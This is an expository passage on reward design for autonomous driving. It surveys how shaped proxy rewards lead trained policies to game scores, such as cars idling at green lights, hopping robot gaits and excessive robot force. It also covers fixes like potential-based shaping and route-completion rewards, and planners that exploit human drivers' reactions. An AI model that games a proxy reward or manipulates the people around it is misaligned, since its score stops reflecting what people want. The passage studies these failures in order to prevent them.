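This was an early result from simulations. The researchers also chose faulty proxies on purpose, so the figure of five out of nine doesn't measure how often engineers write bad ones. Later work has found the same gap between score and intention elsewhere, though without repeating the test of network size. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers from Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, examined simulated humanoid robots trained to walk or crawl. Nine of 67 policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward,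 and two raters judged all nine unnatural. To rule out a quirk of training, the researchers wrote two simple policies by hand, one that hopped facing backwards and one that rocked in place, and these earned similar scores. A robot that scored well at scratching a patient's itch at one point pressed on the arm with over three kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. The raters were two of the researchers, but other raters would be unlikely to approve of that much force.

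### Paying for the means

Much of the gap in driving rewards comes from reward shaping, which adds rewards for supposedly good habits. Designers use it because a drive otherwise gives little feedback. If a car learns only at the end of a 20-minute trip whether it arrived, it is hard to work out which of its thousands of steering commands helped. A small reward at every step for staying near the lane centre makes learning much faster.

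Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 publications they surveyed used shaping, and thought two more arguably did. Some rewarded staying near the lane centre, passing other vehicles or steering straight, and one penalised changing lanes. These are usually good habits, but a car should leave the lane centre to give a cyclist room, and should change lanes to get away from a driver who is weaving. In the surveyed racing game, the car did not take the best line through bends because it always tried to stay in the middle of the track, as its designers acknowledged. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists another common term, a small bonus for every time step without a collision, which a parked car would also receive.

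People want to save fuel, so a car's objective can reasonably include a term for it. The term discourages accelerating out of the way of a crash, but with the right weight, fuel would count for almost nothing against a collision, and people would accept any trade between the two. No weight does this for distance from the lane centre, because nobody wants a car in the centre for its own sake. Adding such a term to guide learning, known as reward shaping, can still seem to work, because it speeds up learning while lowering the best result that the car can reach.

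Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, found a strange example in Roach, a widely used reinforcement-learning planner for the CARLA simulator. Early in training, the car sometimes stopped at green traffic lights and stayed there. Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *PlanRL*, use a reward that calculates the desired speed in the same way as Roach, and their formula helps to explain this behaviour:

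speed reward = 1 − |speed − desired speed| / 6 m/s

At a red light the desired speed is 0, so a stationary car earns the full point at every step. When the light turns green and the desired speed rises to 6 m/s, the stationary car earns nothing. If the light is red for 50 seconds in every minute, waiting there earns 0.83 points per step on average. A moving car can earn 1 point, but the formula takes away half a point for each metre from the lane centre and 0.1 for a noticeable change in steering. A beginner that drives 30 centimetres off centre and keeps correcting its steering earns 0.75. It also risks a crash, which ends the run and all further reward. (The light timings and the beginner's errors are invented.)

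Many of the training runs eventually got past this stage, but Jaeger and colleagues saw a finished policy still slowing down as it approached green lights, presumably so that they would turn red before it arrived.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) distinguishes the reward of a situation, which is what is good about being in it now, from its value, which is the further reward someone can expect from there. Being stopped at a red light has some value to a driver because it comes before crossing the junction. A shaped reward makes the general mistake of treating such value as reward, and can count it again at every step.

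An example with three states shows how badly this can go. An ordinary state has a reward of 0, a preparatory state has a reward of −1, and a goal has a large reward, say 20. The machine can reach the goal only through the preparatory state, and it then returns to the ordinary state, where it spends a long time, say 100 steps on average. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 20 − 1 = 19, or about 0.19 per step.

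Now the designer wrongly gives the preparatory state a reward of +1, a twentieth of the goal's reward. With this reward, the full cycle earns 21 points in 102 steps, about 0.21 per step, but staying in the preparatory state earns 1 per step indefinitely. The policy that maximises the mistaken reward therefore never reaches the goal, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible. Marklund and colleagues prove that, in their example, any fixed amount of confusion between reward and value, however small, has this result if the goal's reward is large enough and the wait for another chance is long enough.

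They leave a more general theorem to future work, and their machine runs forever, whereas a drive ends. Still, the conditions they identify seem somewhat similar to driving. The goal gives a large reward, but the machine can reach it only rarely. The step before it gives little reward itself but is easy to repeat. A car arrives once per trip but can stay in a promising position for as long as its designers allow.

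### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

The best-known safe method pays for changes in how promising a situation is, and not for being in it. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described it in 1999 as potential-based shaping. The designer gives every situation *s* a number Φ(*s*), its potential, which is higher when the situation looks more promising. For a move from *s* to *s′*, the extra reward is

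F(*s*, *s′*) = γ × Φ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. When γ is 1, the extra rewards over a whole drive are

[Φ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + [Φ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + … + [Φ(*s*ₙ) − Φ(*s*ₙ₋₁)] = Φ(*s*ₙ) − Φ(*s*₀)

The potentials of all the intermediate states cancel. If the designer sets Φ to 0 wherever a drive can end, including in a crash, the extra reward adds up to −Φ(*s*₀), which depends only on where the car started. The potentials also cancel when γ is below 1, provided each step's reward is discounted. Since every policy gets the same total, the extra reward cannot change which policy is best.

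Suppose the potential is −2 for each metre from the lane centre, and the car moves out by 1.5 metres to pass a cyclist. It loses 3 points as it moves out and regains them as it returns, however long it spends beside the cyclist. Under the formula that Lim and colleagues use, it loses 0.75 points at every step, or 45 points if the pass takes 60 steps. In the three-state example, a potential would reward the machine for entering the preparatory state but not for staying there.

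To use potential-based shaping, designers have to write the true reward separately from the shaping. For the eight shaped rewards that Knox and colleagues studied closely, nobody had done this or discussed any guarantee of this kind. The method also guarantees only that the shaping won't change which policies are best under the true reward. If the true reward is the number of targets hit in a lagoon, the best policy still circles the lagoon.

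### Tuning until the driving looks right

Engineers usually find the faults in a proxy by watching a trained car, then adjust the weights and train again. All eight teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues worked this way.

The final reward weights suit the roads, traffic and learning algorithm that the engineers used to tune them, and nobody knows how well they will work elsewhere. If none of the practice roads has a cyclist, the weight on passing distance could be almost anything without the engineers noticing. Knox and colleagues also suspect that engineers often tune with short training runs and then train the final policy for longer. In the Atari game that Pan and colleagues studied, the proxy began to fail with longer training. Tuning also makes comparisons between algorithms unfair, because the reward has been adjusted to help one of them.

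Test roads that look easy can reveal flaws in a reward. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), a program suggests the roads on which a designer should try the reward next. One useful suggestion was a nearly empty road with two human-driven cars, which looked easy but made the automated car crash. A simulated designer found better rewards using the program's suggestions than using roads chosen at random or roads that a simple rule rated as hard.

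Knox and colleagues still accept tuning the reward after watching the car drive when the designers adjust only a separate shaping reward, or when the drive teaches them something about what they want and they correct the true reward to match. Neither case requires them to change the goal just because a particular algorithm has trouble reaching it.

Language models can now write reward code and revise it after each round of training. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tested 30 design choices in such systems, and only four clearly helped. Later rounds brought less and less improvement, probably because they mostly adjusted the weights on the same reward terms. A second model sometimes judged the results from video, and in some clips the camera angle hid the outcome it was supposed to score. People noticed and made new videos, but an automatic loop would have kept revising the reward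 using scores from the flawed clips.

### A reward for finishing the route

Jaeger and colleagues offer the best evidence that driving may not need an elaborate score. They removed nearly all the shaping and rewarded one thing, the percentage of the route that the car completes at each step:

reward = route completed in this step × penalty factors − final penalty

Penalty factors between 0 and 1 reduce the reward while the car does something it should normally avoid, such as speeding. A collision or other major offence ends the run, so the car cannot earn the points for the rest of the route. The final penalty is 1 point for a collision or for running a red light, and 0 otherwise. Since a trip offers only 100 points, the car cannot gain by circling or by waiting at a green light.

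Earlier researchers had found that such a simple reward gave the car too little feedback in traffic. Jaeger and colleagues found the same at first, but the result changed when they averaged more driving steps into each policy update. The figures are CARLA driving scores out of 100, which multiply the share of the route completed by a penalty for each offence.

| Reward | 256 steps per update | 1,024 steps per update |
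|---|---|---|
| Shaped reward from Roach | 34 | 2 |
| Route completion | 21 | 38 |

With the shaped reward and the larger updates, the policy learned not to drive on many routes, because a stationary car keeps a good position and heading. With the simple reward, the policy kept improving with scale. Training on 300 million steps instead of 10 million, with larger updates again, raised its score from 31 to 64. Stronger optimisation helped here because the simple reward was close to the score that the researchers wanted to raise.

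The final policy beat the other learned planners on 36 routes of one to two kilometres:

| Planner | How it works | Driving score |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Lite | Hand-written rules | 73 |
| CaRL | Trained on route completion | 64 |
| PlanT | Trained to imitate PDM-Lite | 62 |
| Roach | Trained on the shaped reward | 22 |
| Think2Drive | Trained inside a learned simulator | 7 |

The planner with hand-written rules had an advantage because it knew which kind of dangerous situation was coming. On nuPlan, a second simulator built from recordings of real traffic, CaRL scored 91.3 out of 100 when the other cars replayed their recordings and 90.6 when they reacted to it. A rule-based planner again did slightly better, with 92.8 and 92.1, although a version of CaRL with twice the training reached 93.1 in reacting traffic. Lim and colleagues kept shaped rewards and still reported driving scores 5% and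 11% above those of earlier learned planners on two other CARLA tests, after changing the policy to choose a path instead of controlling the pedals and steering.

CaRL's reward removes most proxies for good driving habits, but it still has the difficulty with risk. A car that crashes halfway gets 50 − 1 = 49 points, and one that stays parked gets 0, so the reward fails the preference check from the previous section. A policy that crashes halfway on one trip in ten averages 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 49 = 94.9 points, more than the 94 points for a policy that never crashes but always stops after 94% of the route. Jaeger and colleagues kept the final penalty small so that a policy early in training would not lose points by starting to drive, and designers of weighted sums make the same compromise. The best possible policy under this reward still finishes without a collision, and in the test the trained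 car hit far fewer vehicles and pedestrians than Roach did.

CaRL's reward has no term for speed because the learning algorithm already favours speed by discounting later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99, waiting 69 steps halves the value of the rest of the route to the learner, so this technical setting also determines how heavily delay is penalised. On nuPlan, where each simulation runs for 15 seconds even if the car has finished its route, CaRL also needed a constant bonus for every frame to keep the car driving carefully until the end.

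The scores' omissions matter more for a car driving among people. The planner receives the exact position of everything around it, which a real car has to estimate from its sensors. Jaeger and colleagues trained and tested it in the same CARLA towns, at speeds up to 80 km/h, and have not tried it on a real vehicle. The CARLA driving score ignores comfort, and since nobody has measured what people find comfortable in that simulator, the researchers set wide comfort limits that might allow an unpleasant ride. The car loses no points if a pedestrian jumps back unhurt. The researchers designed the reward to have the same best policy as the driving score, so a high score shows that the planner optimised the benchmark well, but not that the benchmark measures what people want.

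The nuPlan score includes comfort and the time left before a possible collision, but the same drive can score differently depending on how the surrounding cars are simulated. Jaeger and colleagues replayed the recorded drives of real people, which scored 93.5 when the surrounding cars also followed their recordings. They scored 80.3 when the surrounding cars reacted to what was around them, because a recorded driver cannot respond to a car that is no longer where it was in the recording.

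## When other road users respond to the car

Drivers and pedestrians near a car watch it, guess what it will do next and act on that guess, so the car must account for their reactions to score its options properly.

Many planners ignore these responses and work in two steps. They predict where everyone will be over the next few seconds, then search for the best path around those positions. Sun, Zhan and colleagues explain in *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) that the prediction may assume a person keeps moving at the same speed, or may come from a learned model of human drivers.

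Either way, the car finishes its prediction before it chooses what to do. Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues (2018), in *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, instead treat a merge as a mathematical game, in which each player's result depends on everyone's choices. Solving such a game for continuous steering and speed takes too long for a moving car, so they solve a simpler, longer-range game and use its results to guide a detailed short-range planner.

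### Who goes first at a crossing

A small game shows the difficulty. A car and a pedestrian reach a crossing without lights at the same moment, and each must go or hold back without knowing what the other will do. The points are invented, with the car's first and the pedestrian's second:

| | Pedestrian waits | Pedestrian crosses |
|---|---|---|
| Car goes | 2, 0 | −100, −1,000 |
| Car yields | 0, 0 | 0, 2 |

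Getting through first is worth 2 points to either side. A collision costs the car's side 100 points and the pedestrian 1,000.

An outcome is stable, or a Nash equilibrium, if neither player could do better by changing only their own choice. It is stable for the car to go and the pedestrian to wait, because the car would lose 2 points by yielding and the pedestrian would lose 1,000 by stepping out. It is also stable for the car to yield and the pedestrian to cross, because the car would lose 100 points by going and the pedestrian would lose 2 by waiting. If both hold back, the outcome isn't stable, because either could gain 2 points by going.

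Both stable outcomes are safe, and both are possible with the same brakes on the same road. Physics determines whether the car can stop in time, but who should go first depends on the points and on what each side expects the other to do. If the car estimates the chance of the pedestrian crossing at *q*, the expected value of going is (1 − *q*) × 2 − *q* × 100, which is positive only when *q* is below 1 in 51. For the pedestrian, the expected value of crossing is positive only when the chance of the car going is below 1 in 501.

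(There is a third equilibrium, in which both choose at random, the car going once in 501 encounters and the pedestrian crossing once in 51. They would both hold back about 98% of the time and collide once in 25,551 encounters. It is fragile, because a slightly more hesitant pedestrian makes going the car's best choice every time.)

Now suppose the car shows its choice early, by slowing down or keeping its speed, and the pedestrian sees this before deciding. The pedestrian's best reply is to wait if the car keeps going and to cross if it slows. The car can therefore choose between the two stable outcomes, and its control objective determines which. If the objective counts only the car's own points, the car goes first. If the pedestrian steps out first, the car's best reply is to yield.

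### Counting the other person's points

Psychologists use the term social value orientation for how people weigh their own results against other people's. Driving researchers write it as an angle *a*:

score = cos(*a*) × own points + sin(*a*) × other person's points

At 0 degrees only the car's own points count, at 45 degrees both sides' points count equally, and at 90 degrees only the other person's points count. A negative angle rewards the car for making the other person worse off. In the crossing game, a car with angle *a* scores 2 cos(*a*) if it goes and the pedestrian waits, and 2 sin(*a*) if it yields and the pedestrian crosses.

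| Angle | Car goes, pedestrian waits | Car yields, pedestrian crosses | Going pays if the chance of the pedestrian crossing is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 2.00 | 0 | 1 in 51 |
| 30° | 1.73 | 1.00 | 1 in 340 |
| 45° | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1 in 552 |
| 60° | 1.00 | 1.73 | 1 in 919 |
| 90° | 0 | 2.00 | never |

The two scores are equal at 45 degrees. A car that can choose first goes if its angle is smaller and yields if its angle is larger. The last column comes from comparing going with yielding when the car is unsure whether the pedestrian will wait, which gives a limit of 2 / (102 + 1,002 × tan *a*). A car at 30 degrees still scores higher by going first, but it needs to be far surer than a car at 0 degrees that the pedestrian will wait.

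The switch falls at 45 degrees only because both sides gain the same from going first. In general, it falls where tan(*a*) equals the car's gain divided by the pedestrian's. If three people in the car each gain 2 points, the switch moves to 72 degrees. If instead the pedestrian gains 4 points because it is raining, it moves to 27 degrees. Nothing outside the game determines how many points a dry coat is worth compared with a passenger's time, so the designer has to decide.

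Both outcomes remain stable at any angle between 0 and 90 degrees. If a pedestrian has clearly decided to wait, for example, the car should still go, because otherwise neither would move.

Tian, Zhu and colleagues (2025), who present the traffic generator *SocialDriveGen* for testing automated vehicles, argue that the single angle can give the same value to a reckless driver, who cares little about anyone's safety including his own, and a selfish one, who cares a lot about his own. They also point out that drivers can rarely tell where other people are trying to go. Their formula therefore applies the angle only to safety, comfort and normal driving, and uses a separate weight to set how much these count relative to the driver's own goal.

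That change matters in the crossing game. The pedestrian gets 1,000 points for safety, which any driver can guess, and 2 points for getting somewhere sooner. If the car leaves out those 2 points, going first scores 2 and yielding scores 0 at every angle, so the switch at 45 degrees disappears and the car never yields just to save the pedestrian time.

### Cars that freeze

Suppose the car treats pedestrians as moving obstacles, each with a 0.5% chance of stepping out whatever the car does, and counts only its own points. With one pedestrian at the kerb, the risk is well below the car's limit of 1 in 51, or 1.96%, so the car goes. With three, the chance that at least one steps out is 1.49%, and the car still goes. With four, the chance is 1.99%, and the car stops. On a busy street, more people arrive before these four leave, so the car may never move.

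In a dense enough crowd, a planner rates every path as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes pointless detours although a usable path normally exists. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the Robot*, called this the freezing robot problem. Other researchers had tried to solve it by predicting each person more accurately or by limiting the uncertainty of the predictions. Trautman and Krause argued that neither addresses the cause. Even an exact forecast of every person's path may leave no gap, because people get through crowds by making room for each other, and a planner that treats them as obstacles doesn't account for this.

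One study developed a statistical model of how people's paths depend on one another and tested it on recordings of pedestrians entering and leaving a building. Paths planned with the model were about as good as those of the real pedestrians, or better, while a planner that only limited the uncertainty in its predictions was far too cautious. The recorded pedestrians could not react to a robot, though, so the test could not show whether they would have made room for one.

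In the example with four pedestrians, edging forward might lower each person's chance of stepping out from 0.5% to 0.1%. The chance that any of them steps out is then about 0.4%, so the car can go. A planner that fixes its predictions before choosing an action cannot find this solution.

Overcautious cars have also annoyed people on real roads. Dorsa Sadigh, who studies human-robot interaction at Stanford, told Quanta Magazine in 2020 that she had often been stuck in San Francisco behind a self-driving car that had stalled to avoid something like a plastic bag blowing in the wind. Her anecdote is about caution in general, since a bag can't make room for the car, but drivers behind a stalled car lose time whatever the reason.

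### Cars that push

A car that models its effect on people can avoid freezing, but it can also use that effect to serve its own objective. In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) modelled a human driver as maximizing a reward function, which they estimated from people's driving. For each plan the car might follow, the planner computes the driver's best response over the next moments and scores the plan and response together. This assumes that the driver can foresee the car's plan over that short time.

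With this model, the car would merge in front of a human driver because it predicted the driver would brake. A planner that treats the driver's car as an obstacle would wait for a gap.

The researchers then tested the method on people in a driving simulator. They added terms to the car's reward for effects on the person, such as getting them to slow down, move to one side, or go first at a junction. They did not program how the car should achieve these effects. To slow the person down, the car merged in front. To move the person sideways, it left more room on one side of the road. At the junction it backed up slightly, and the person went first. People generally responded as the researchers intended, although the car's model of them was imperfect. The study was small, and people may respond differently on a real road, where they could get hurt.

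The same planner can be polite or pushy, depending on its reward. In the crossing game, a selfish car would benefit from visibly keeping its speed up, because the pedestrian loses ten times as much as the car in a collision and therefore gives way at a much lower risk of collision. A planner that predicts people's responses accurately will use this advantage unless its objective penalizes doing so.

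Sun and colleagues propose such a penalty, which they call courtesy. The car loses points for the inconvenience its plan causes another driver, compared with what that driver could otherwise have done. They also found that adding courtesy helps explain how people drive in recordings of real traffic.

Suppose inconvenience in the crossing game is measured against an empty road, where the pedestrian would have gained 2 points. If the car goes first, it causes 2 points of inconvenience, so with a courtesy weight of *c* its score is 2 − 2*c*. Yielding scores 0, so the car should yield when *c* is above 1, the same switching point as 45 degrees. But if inconvenience is measured against a car that keeps its speed, the pedestrian would have had to wait anyway. Going first then causes no inconvenience, so the car goes however large *c* is. Choosing the comparison means deciding whether the pedestrian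 was entitled to cross.

### Pedestrians who push back

In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, Adam Millard-Ball (2018) used a similar game to argue that pedestrians would take advantage of automated vehicles. Someone who steps in front of a human driver takes a risk, because the driver may be drunk, distracted or unwilling to stop. If one driver in 200 would not stop, stepping out in the crossing game is worth 0.995 × 2 − 0.005 × 1,000, or about −3 points, so it is better to wait. If people know that automated cars fail to stop only once in 100,000 encounters, stepping out is worth 1.99 points, and everybody crosses.

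The passengers then get 0 points at every crossing. Millard-Ball thought this could help make city neighbourhoods friendlier to people on foot, but could also discourage people from using automated vehicles, because they would be slow in busy areas.

Changing the car's objective is a poor remedy. To make waiting the better choice for pedestrians, the car would have to keep going with somebody in front of it at least once in every 501 encounters, which no regulator would accept. Fines or railings would make stepping out less attractive without threatening anyone's life, but a city would have to introduce them, and pedestrians may object.

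There is little field evidence on whether people would behave this way. In *Ghost Driver*, Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues (2016) hid a driver inside a car-seat costume so that the car seemed driverless. They studied 67 people who met it at a crosswalk and a traffic circle. Pedestrians reported seeing no driver but dealt with the car smoothly, except when it moved into the crosswalk just as they were about to cross. These people had no reason to believe that the car would always stop, so the study can't show what they would do after a year with such cars. A pedestrian may also doubt that the car has seen them, which in the game raises the chance of a collision and makes waiting more attractive.

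### Training among copies of itself

Writing a model of every other road user is hard, so some researchers let the simulated road users learn as well. In self-play, copies of one policy control all the vehicles in a simulator and improve together. DeepMind's chess program also learned through self-play.

Chess is a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In such games, a simple score for winning is enough to produce strong play against any opponent, as Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) explain in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*. Driving is different because everyone loses in a collision and benefits from agreeing who goes first.

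In the crossing game, copies might learn that the car always goes, or that the pedestrian always does. Each convention earns a total of 2 points per encounter and never causes a collision, so self-play doesn't reveal a problem with either. If a car trained on the first convention meets people who use the second, both go. In the reverse case, both wait.

The largest experiment of this kind comes from Apple. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator called Gigaflow in which one network controls up to 150 cars, trucks, cyclists and pedestrians at once. A full training run covers 1.6 billion km, or 9,500 years of driving, and takes under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. The training uses no recordings of human drivers.

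The reward gives each road user credit for reaching its goal and for staying centred and aligned with the lane. It penalises collisions, running red lights or stop signs, and harsh acceleration or jerk. The weights vary randomly between road users. Each copy receives its own weights as an input but cannot see anyone else's, so it has to drive without knowing what the others are rewarded for. Some copies drive cautiously, others are likely to run traffic lights, and a few may drive against the traffic.

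The trained policy beat the best earlier planners on three benchmarks, CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax, though it wasn't trained on any of them. The benchmarks define good driving in contradictory ways. CARLA penalizes running a red light almost as heavily as hitting another vehicle, while nuPlan doesn't penalize it. On Waymax the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios, and the researchers judged only five to be avoidable and the policy's fault. The others were mostly caused by simulated drivers swerving into the car, or occurred in scenarios that began with two road users already touching.

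In Gigaflow itself, the policy averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving, or more than 3 million km, between incidents. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) cites human rates of one police-reported crash per 800,000 km in the United States and as many as one crash per 24,800 km in San Francisco. The comparison favors the policy, because every other road user in that test was a copy of it and had learned the same conventions. The three benchmarks are better evidence that it can handle unfamiliar traffic, but the other drivers in them are either controlled by rules or replayed from recordings.

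### Conventions that nobody chose

Researchers at the University of Tartu in Estonia examined which conventions self-play produces. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained policies on a map of their own city with a reward modelled on Gigaflow's. A car earns 0.25 points for each waypoint it reaches, and waypoints are about five seconds apart. A collision costs up to 1 point, plus a tenth of that for every metre per second of speed, depending on a random weight between 0 and 1. Even the most careful driver therefore loses only 2 points for a collision at 10 metres per second, which is what it earns from eight waypoints, or about 40 seconds of driving. (For drivers with a weight of 0.5 or more, a collision also ends the run and any further reward.)

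They then set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car on a side road marked with a give-way line. No cars collided, though each pair would have if both had kept their speed. But in 59% of cases the car on the main road gave way to the one on the side road, the reverse of what traffic law requires. When the researchers removed the lines from the policy's input, its behaviour changed in only one of the 63 cases. The policy had settled who went first by some convention of its own.

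The reward had no penalty for ignoring these lines. The city map does not distinguish yield signs from stop signs, and the researchers did not want the car to stop when nobody was coming. They have not yet found a general way to compute whether a car has given way properly. Gigaflow's reward does penalise running stop signs, and its policy is about ten times larger than the Tartu policies. The Tartu policies scored between 17 and 30 out of 100 on three CARLA tests, against 92 to 99 for Gigaflow, so a better policy may not behave the same way.

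At crosswalks, the policy stopped for 39% of pedestrians waiting to cross. With pedestrians already walking, it stopped in 14% of cases, passed behind them in 71% and drove across in front of them in 15%. The simulated pedestrians followed fixed paths in training, so none of them stepped back or hurried because of the car.

The results in CARLA also include a form of freezing. About 17% of the scenarios ended with the car blocked. In some of these, it had pulled out to pass another vehicle and met an oncoming one. Both braked, and neither tried to resolve the situation. The researchers suggest that the policy relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate, as copies of itself had done in training.

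Careless drivers also endangered careful ones. In training, 49% of collisions involved at least one vehicle with a collision weight (how heavily its reward penalised collisions) below 0.1, although such vehicles appear in only about 19% of pairs. The other vehicle's collision weight made little difference, so even a careful policy has limited ability to avoid collisions with a careless driver.

### Borrowing conventions from people

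Cornelisse and colleagues tried to supply the missing conventions with recorded human driving. Their reward is only +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. They first train a small policy to imitate human drivers. They then train the main policy by self-play and penalise it for actions that the imitator would be unlikely to choose. The main policy gets the equivalent of about 63 years of simulated driving, but the imitator needs only a little human data.

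To test it, they placed the trained car among vehicles that replayed recorded human drives, and counted the collisions that were the car's fault.

| Human driving used | Collisions caused by the car | Car left the road |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% |

Half an hour of human data cut these collisions by two thirds, and more data hardly helped. A car trained without human data might drive through narrow gaps, while one trained with it waited for others to pass. The car trained with human data left the road more often, though, and the replayed drivers could not make room or lose patience. *TerraZero* (2026), a paper on another self-play simulator, notes that an earlier method of this kind has the disadvantage of tying the policy to recorded behaviour and discouraging exploration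 beyond it.

The policy learns some conventions from the data without anyone writing them into the reward. Researchers can also try to estimate the reward itself from people's behaviour, which is a separate problem.

### Games that are easier to solve

Self-play may not settle on a stable outcome, because one driver's improvement can undo another's. Yan and Liu (2026), in *Markov Potential Game and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, avoid this by restricting the rewards so that driving becomes a potential game. In such a game, there is one function of all the drivers' choices, called the potential, and whenever one driver alone changes what it does, the potential changes by the same amount as that driver's reward. (This potential scores the joint behaviour of all drivers, whereas the one in potential-based shaping scores a situation.) Training can then raise the potential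 until no driver can do better by changing its behaviour alone, which is a stable outcome.

Yan and Liu prove that driving is a potential game if one driver's actions do not directly move another's vehicle and each reward term either depends on one vehicle alone or affects both vehicles in a pair equally. The crossing game does not meet the second condition, because the pedestrian loses more than the car in a collision. If both sides lost 1,000 points, the potential would be 2 for either stable outcome, 0 if both held back and −998 if both went. Training that raised the potential would lead to one of the stable outcomes, but the potential would not determine which, because it is the same for both.

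With the original points, a designer could restore the property by dividing all of the pedestrian's points by about ten. The potential is then 2 when the car goes first and 0.2 when the pedestrian does, so maximising it sends the car first. But this counts the pedestrian's time at a tenth of its value. The problem is smaller between two similar cars, the case Yan and Liu study.

In their example, one car joins a motorway from a ramp among eight others, much as in the earlier on-ramp experiment. Every driver loses (speed − 15)² points for straying from 15 metres per second and (acceleration)² for a rough ride. Further terms penalise closing in on another car in the same lane, or reaching the merging point at nearly the same time as a car in the other lane. They tested the trained car 500 times with each of three kinds of surrounding driver:

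| Surrounding drivers | Collisions in 500 tests | Average speed of the merging car |
|---|---|---|
| Same trained policy | 0 | 11.0 m/s |
| Standard car-following rules | 0 | 5.7 m/s |
| Constant speed, no reaction | 15.4 | 1.8 m/s |

The car was about twice as fast among drivers who had learned the same policy as among drivers who followed standard rules. When other drivers did not react at all, it crashed in 3% of tests, almost exactly as often as a car trained without game theory, which had 15.6 collisions in 500 tests. The collision figures are averages over five training runs.

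Yan and Liu also tried the policy in 100 merges using recorded traffic from the I-80 motorway in California. Neither the policy nor the human drivers it replaced had any collisions. The policy's minimum gap averaged 11.5 metres, compared with 9.5 for the human drivers, but it drove slightly slower, at 7.1 metres per second against 7.9. The people in the recording were driving at about half the speed that the model assumes everybody wants. Some may have been stuck in traffic and wanted to go faster, but the recording can't show whether they did.

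Real drivers differ, so *Meta-Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Fast Adaptation of Interactive Policies* (Yan, Vamvoudakis and Liu, 2026) keeps the same rewards but varies the weight on each surrounding driver's speed term. A driver with a high weight is aggressive and tends to keep its speed at the expense of distance. The starting policy is trained to adapt to a new mixture of drivers in a few steps. In the examples shown, it matched a policy trained specifically for that mixture after about ten steps.

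In 5,000 simulated merges, the adapted policy had no collisions, and a policy trained on one mixture and then adapted to another had six. The ride was rougher, with an average jerk of 0.64 metres per second cubed against 0.12. The adaptation uses the potential for the new mixture, which includes every driver's weight. A car on a real motorway would have to estimate these weights from a few seconds of other people's driving, and the other drivers would not adapt with the same algorithm.

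Another option is to reward yielding directly. In *SIGN-MAPPO*, Fan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) train connected automated cars to choose between stopping and going at a junction without lights, shared with simulated human drivers. A car earns points for giving way to a longer queue and loses points for going when it is risky. In the main simulation, 0.10% of cases ended in a collision, but the safety margins narrowed when the human drivers became harder to predict.

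All of these researchers had to decide what the other drivers want before training could begin:

| Study | Who controls the other vehicles in training | What those drivers want |
|---|---|---|
| Cusumano-Towner and colleagues | Copies of the policy | To reach a goal safely, smoothly and legally, with random weights |
| Sisask and colleagues | Copies of the policy | Much the same, but with no penalty for ignoring a give-way line |
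| Cornelisse and colleagues | Copies of the policy | To reach a goal (+1) without a crash (−1), while driving somewhat like people |
| Yan and Liu | Copies of the policy | 15 m/s, gentle acceleration and distance from others |
| Yan and colleagues | Copies of the policy | The same, with a different weight on speed for each driver |
| Fan and colleagues | Simulated human drivers | A hesitant, normal or aggressive style, with random variation |

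None of these rewards describes a driver who waves a pedestrian across, or one who speeds up to stop another car from merging. Random weights cover more kinds of driver than a single set of weights does, but only drivers who care about the listed attributes.

None of the six studies tested its policy with live people who could respond to it, either. Among recorded drivers, a car that cuts in sharply can score well as long as there is enough room in the recording. In the simulator experiments of Sadigh and colleagues, people could respond, and the car changed what they did.

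## Moral rules as costs, constraints or ranked priorities

A courtesy weight trades inconvenience to another driver against time saved, so a large enough saving of time can outweigh any amount of rudeness. Most people think a driver also has duties that no saving of time can outweigh, such as not steering at a pedestrian. A designer who agrees has to find a way to write those duties into the car's objective.

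Moral philosophers disagree about whether such duties exist. Consequentialists judge an act only by its outcomes. Deontologists hold that some choices are required or forbidden for other reasons, even when breaking the rule would lead to a better outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* contrasts both with virtue ethics, which assesses a person's character.

Gerdes and Thornton noticed that control engineers already have mathematics for both ways of judging an act. Their argument runs as follows:

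1. A theory that judges acts by their outcomes works like a cost function.
2. A theory of duties works like a set of constraints.
3. A cost function is not enough, because nobody can write a complete one or supply the information it needs, and clear priorities disappear into its trade-offs.
4. Constraints are not enough, because duties can conflict and leave the car with no permitted action.
5. A car therefore needs both.

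### Outcomes as costs

If an engineer could write a formula that captured everything morally relevant about an outcome, a controller that minimised it would always choose the best act available. A car with this controller would replan many times a second, so it would judge each act separately by its expected results. Philosophers call this approach act consequentialism.

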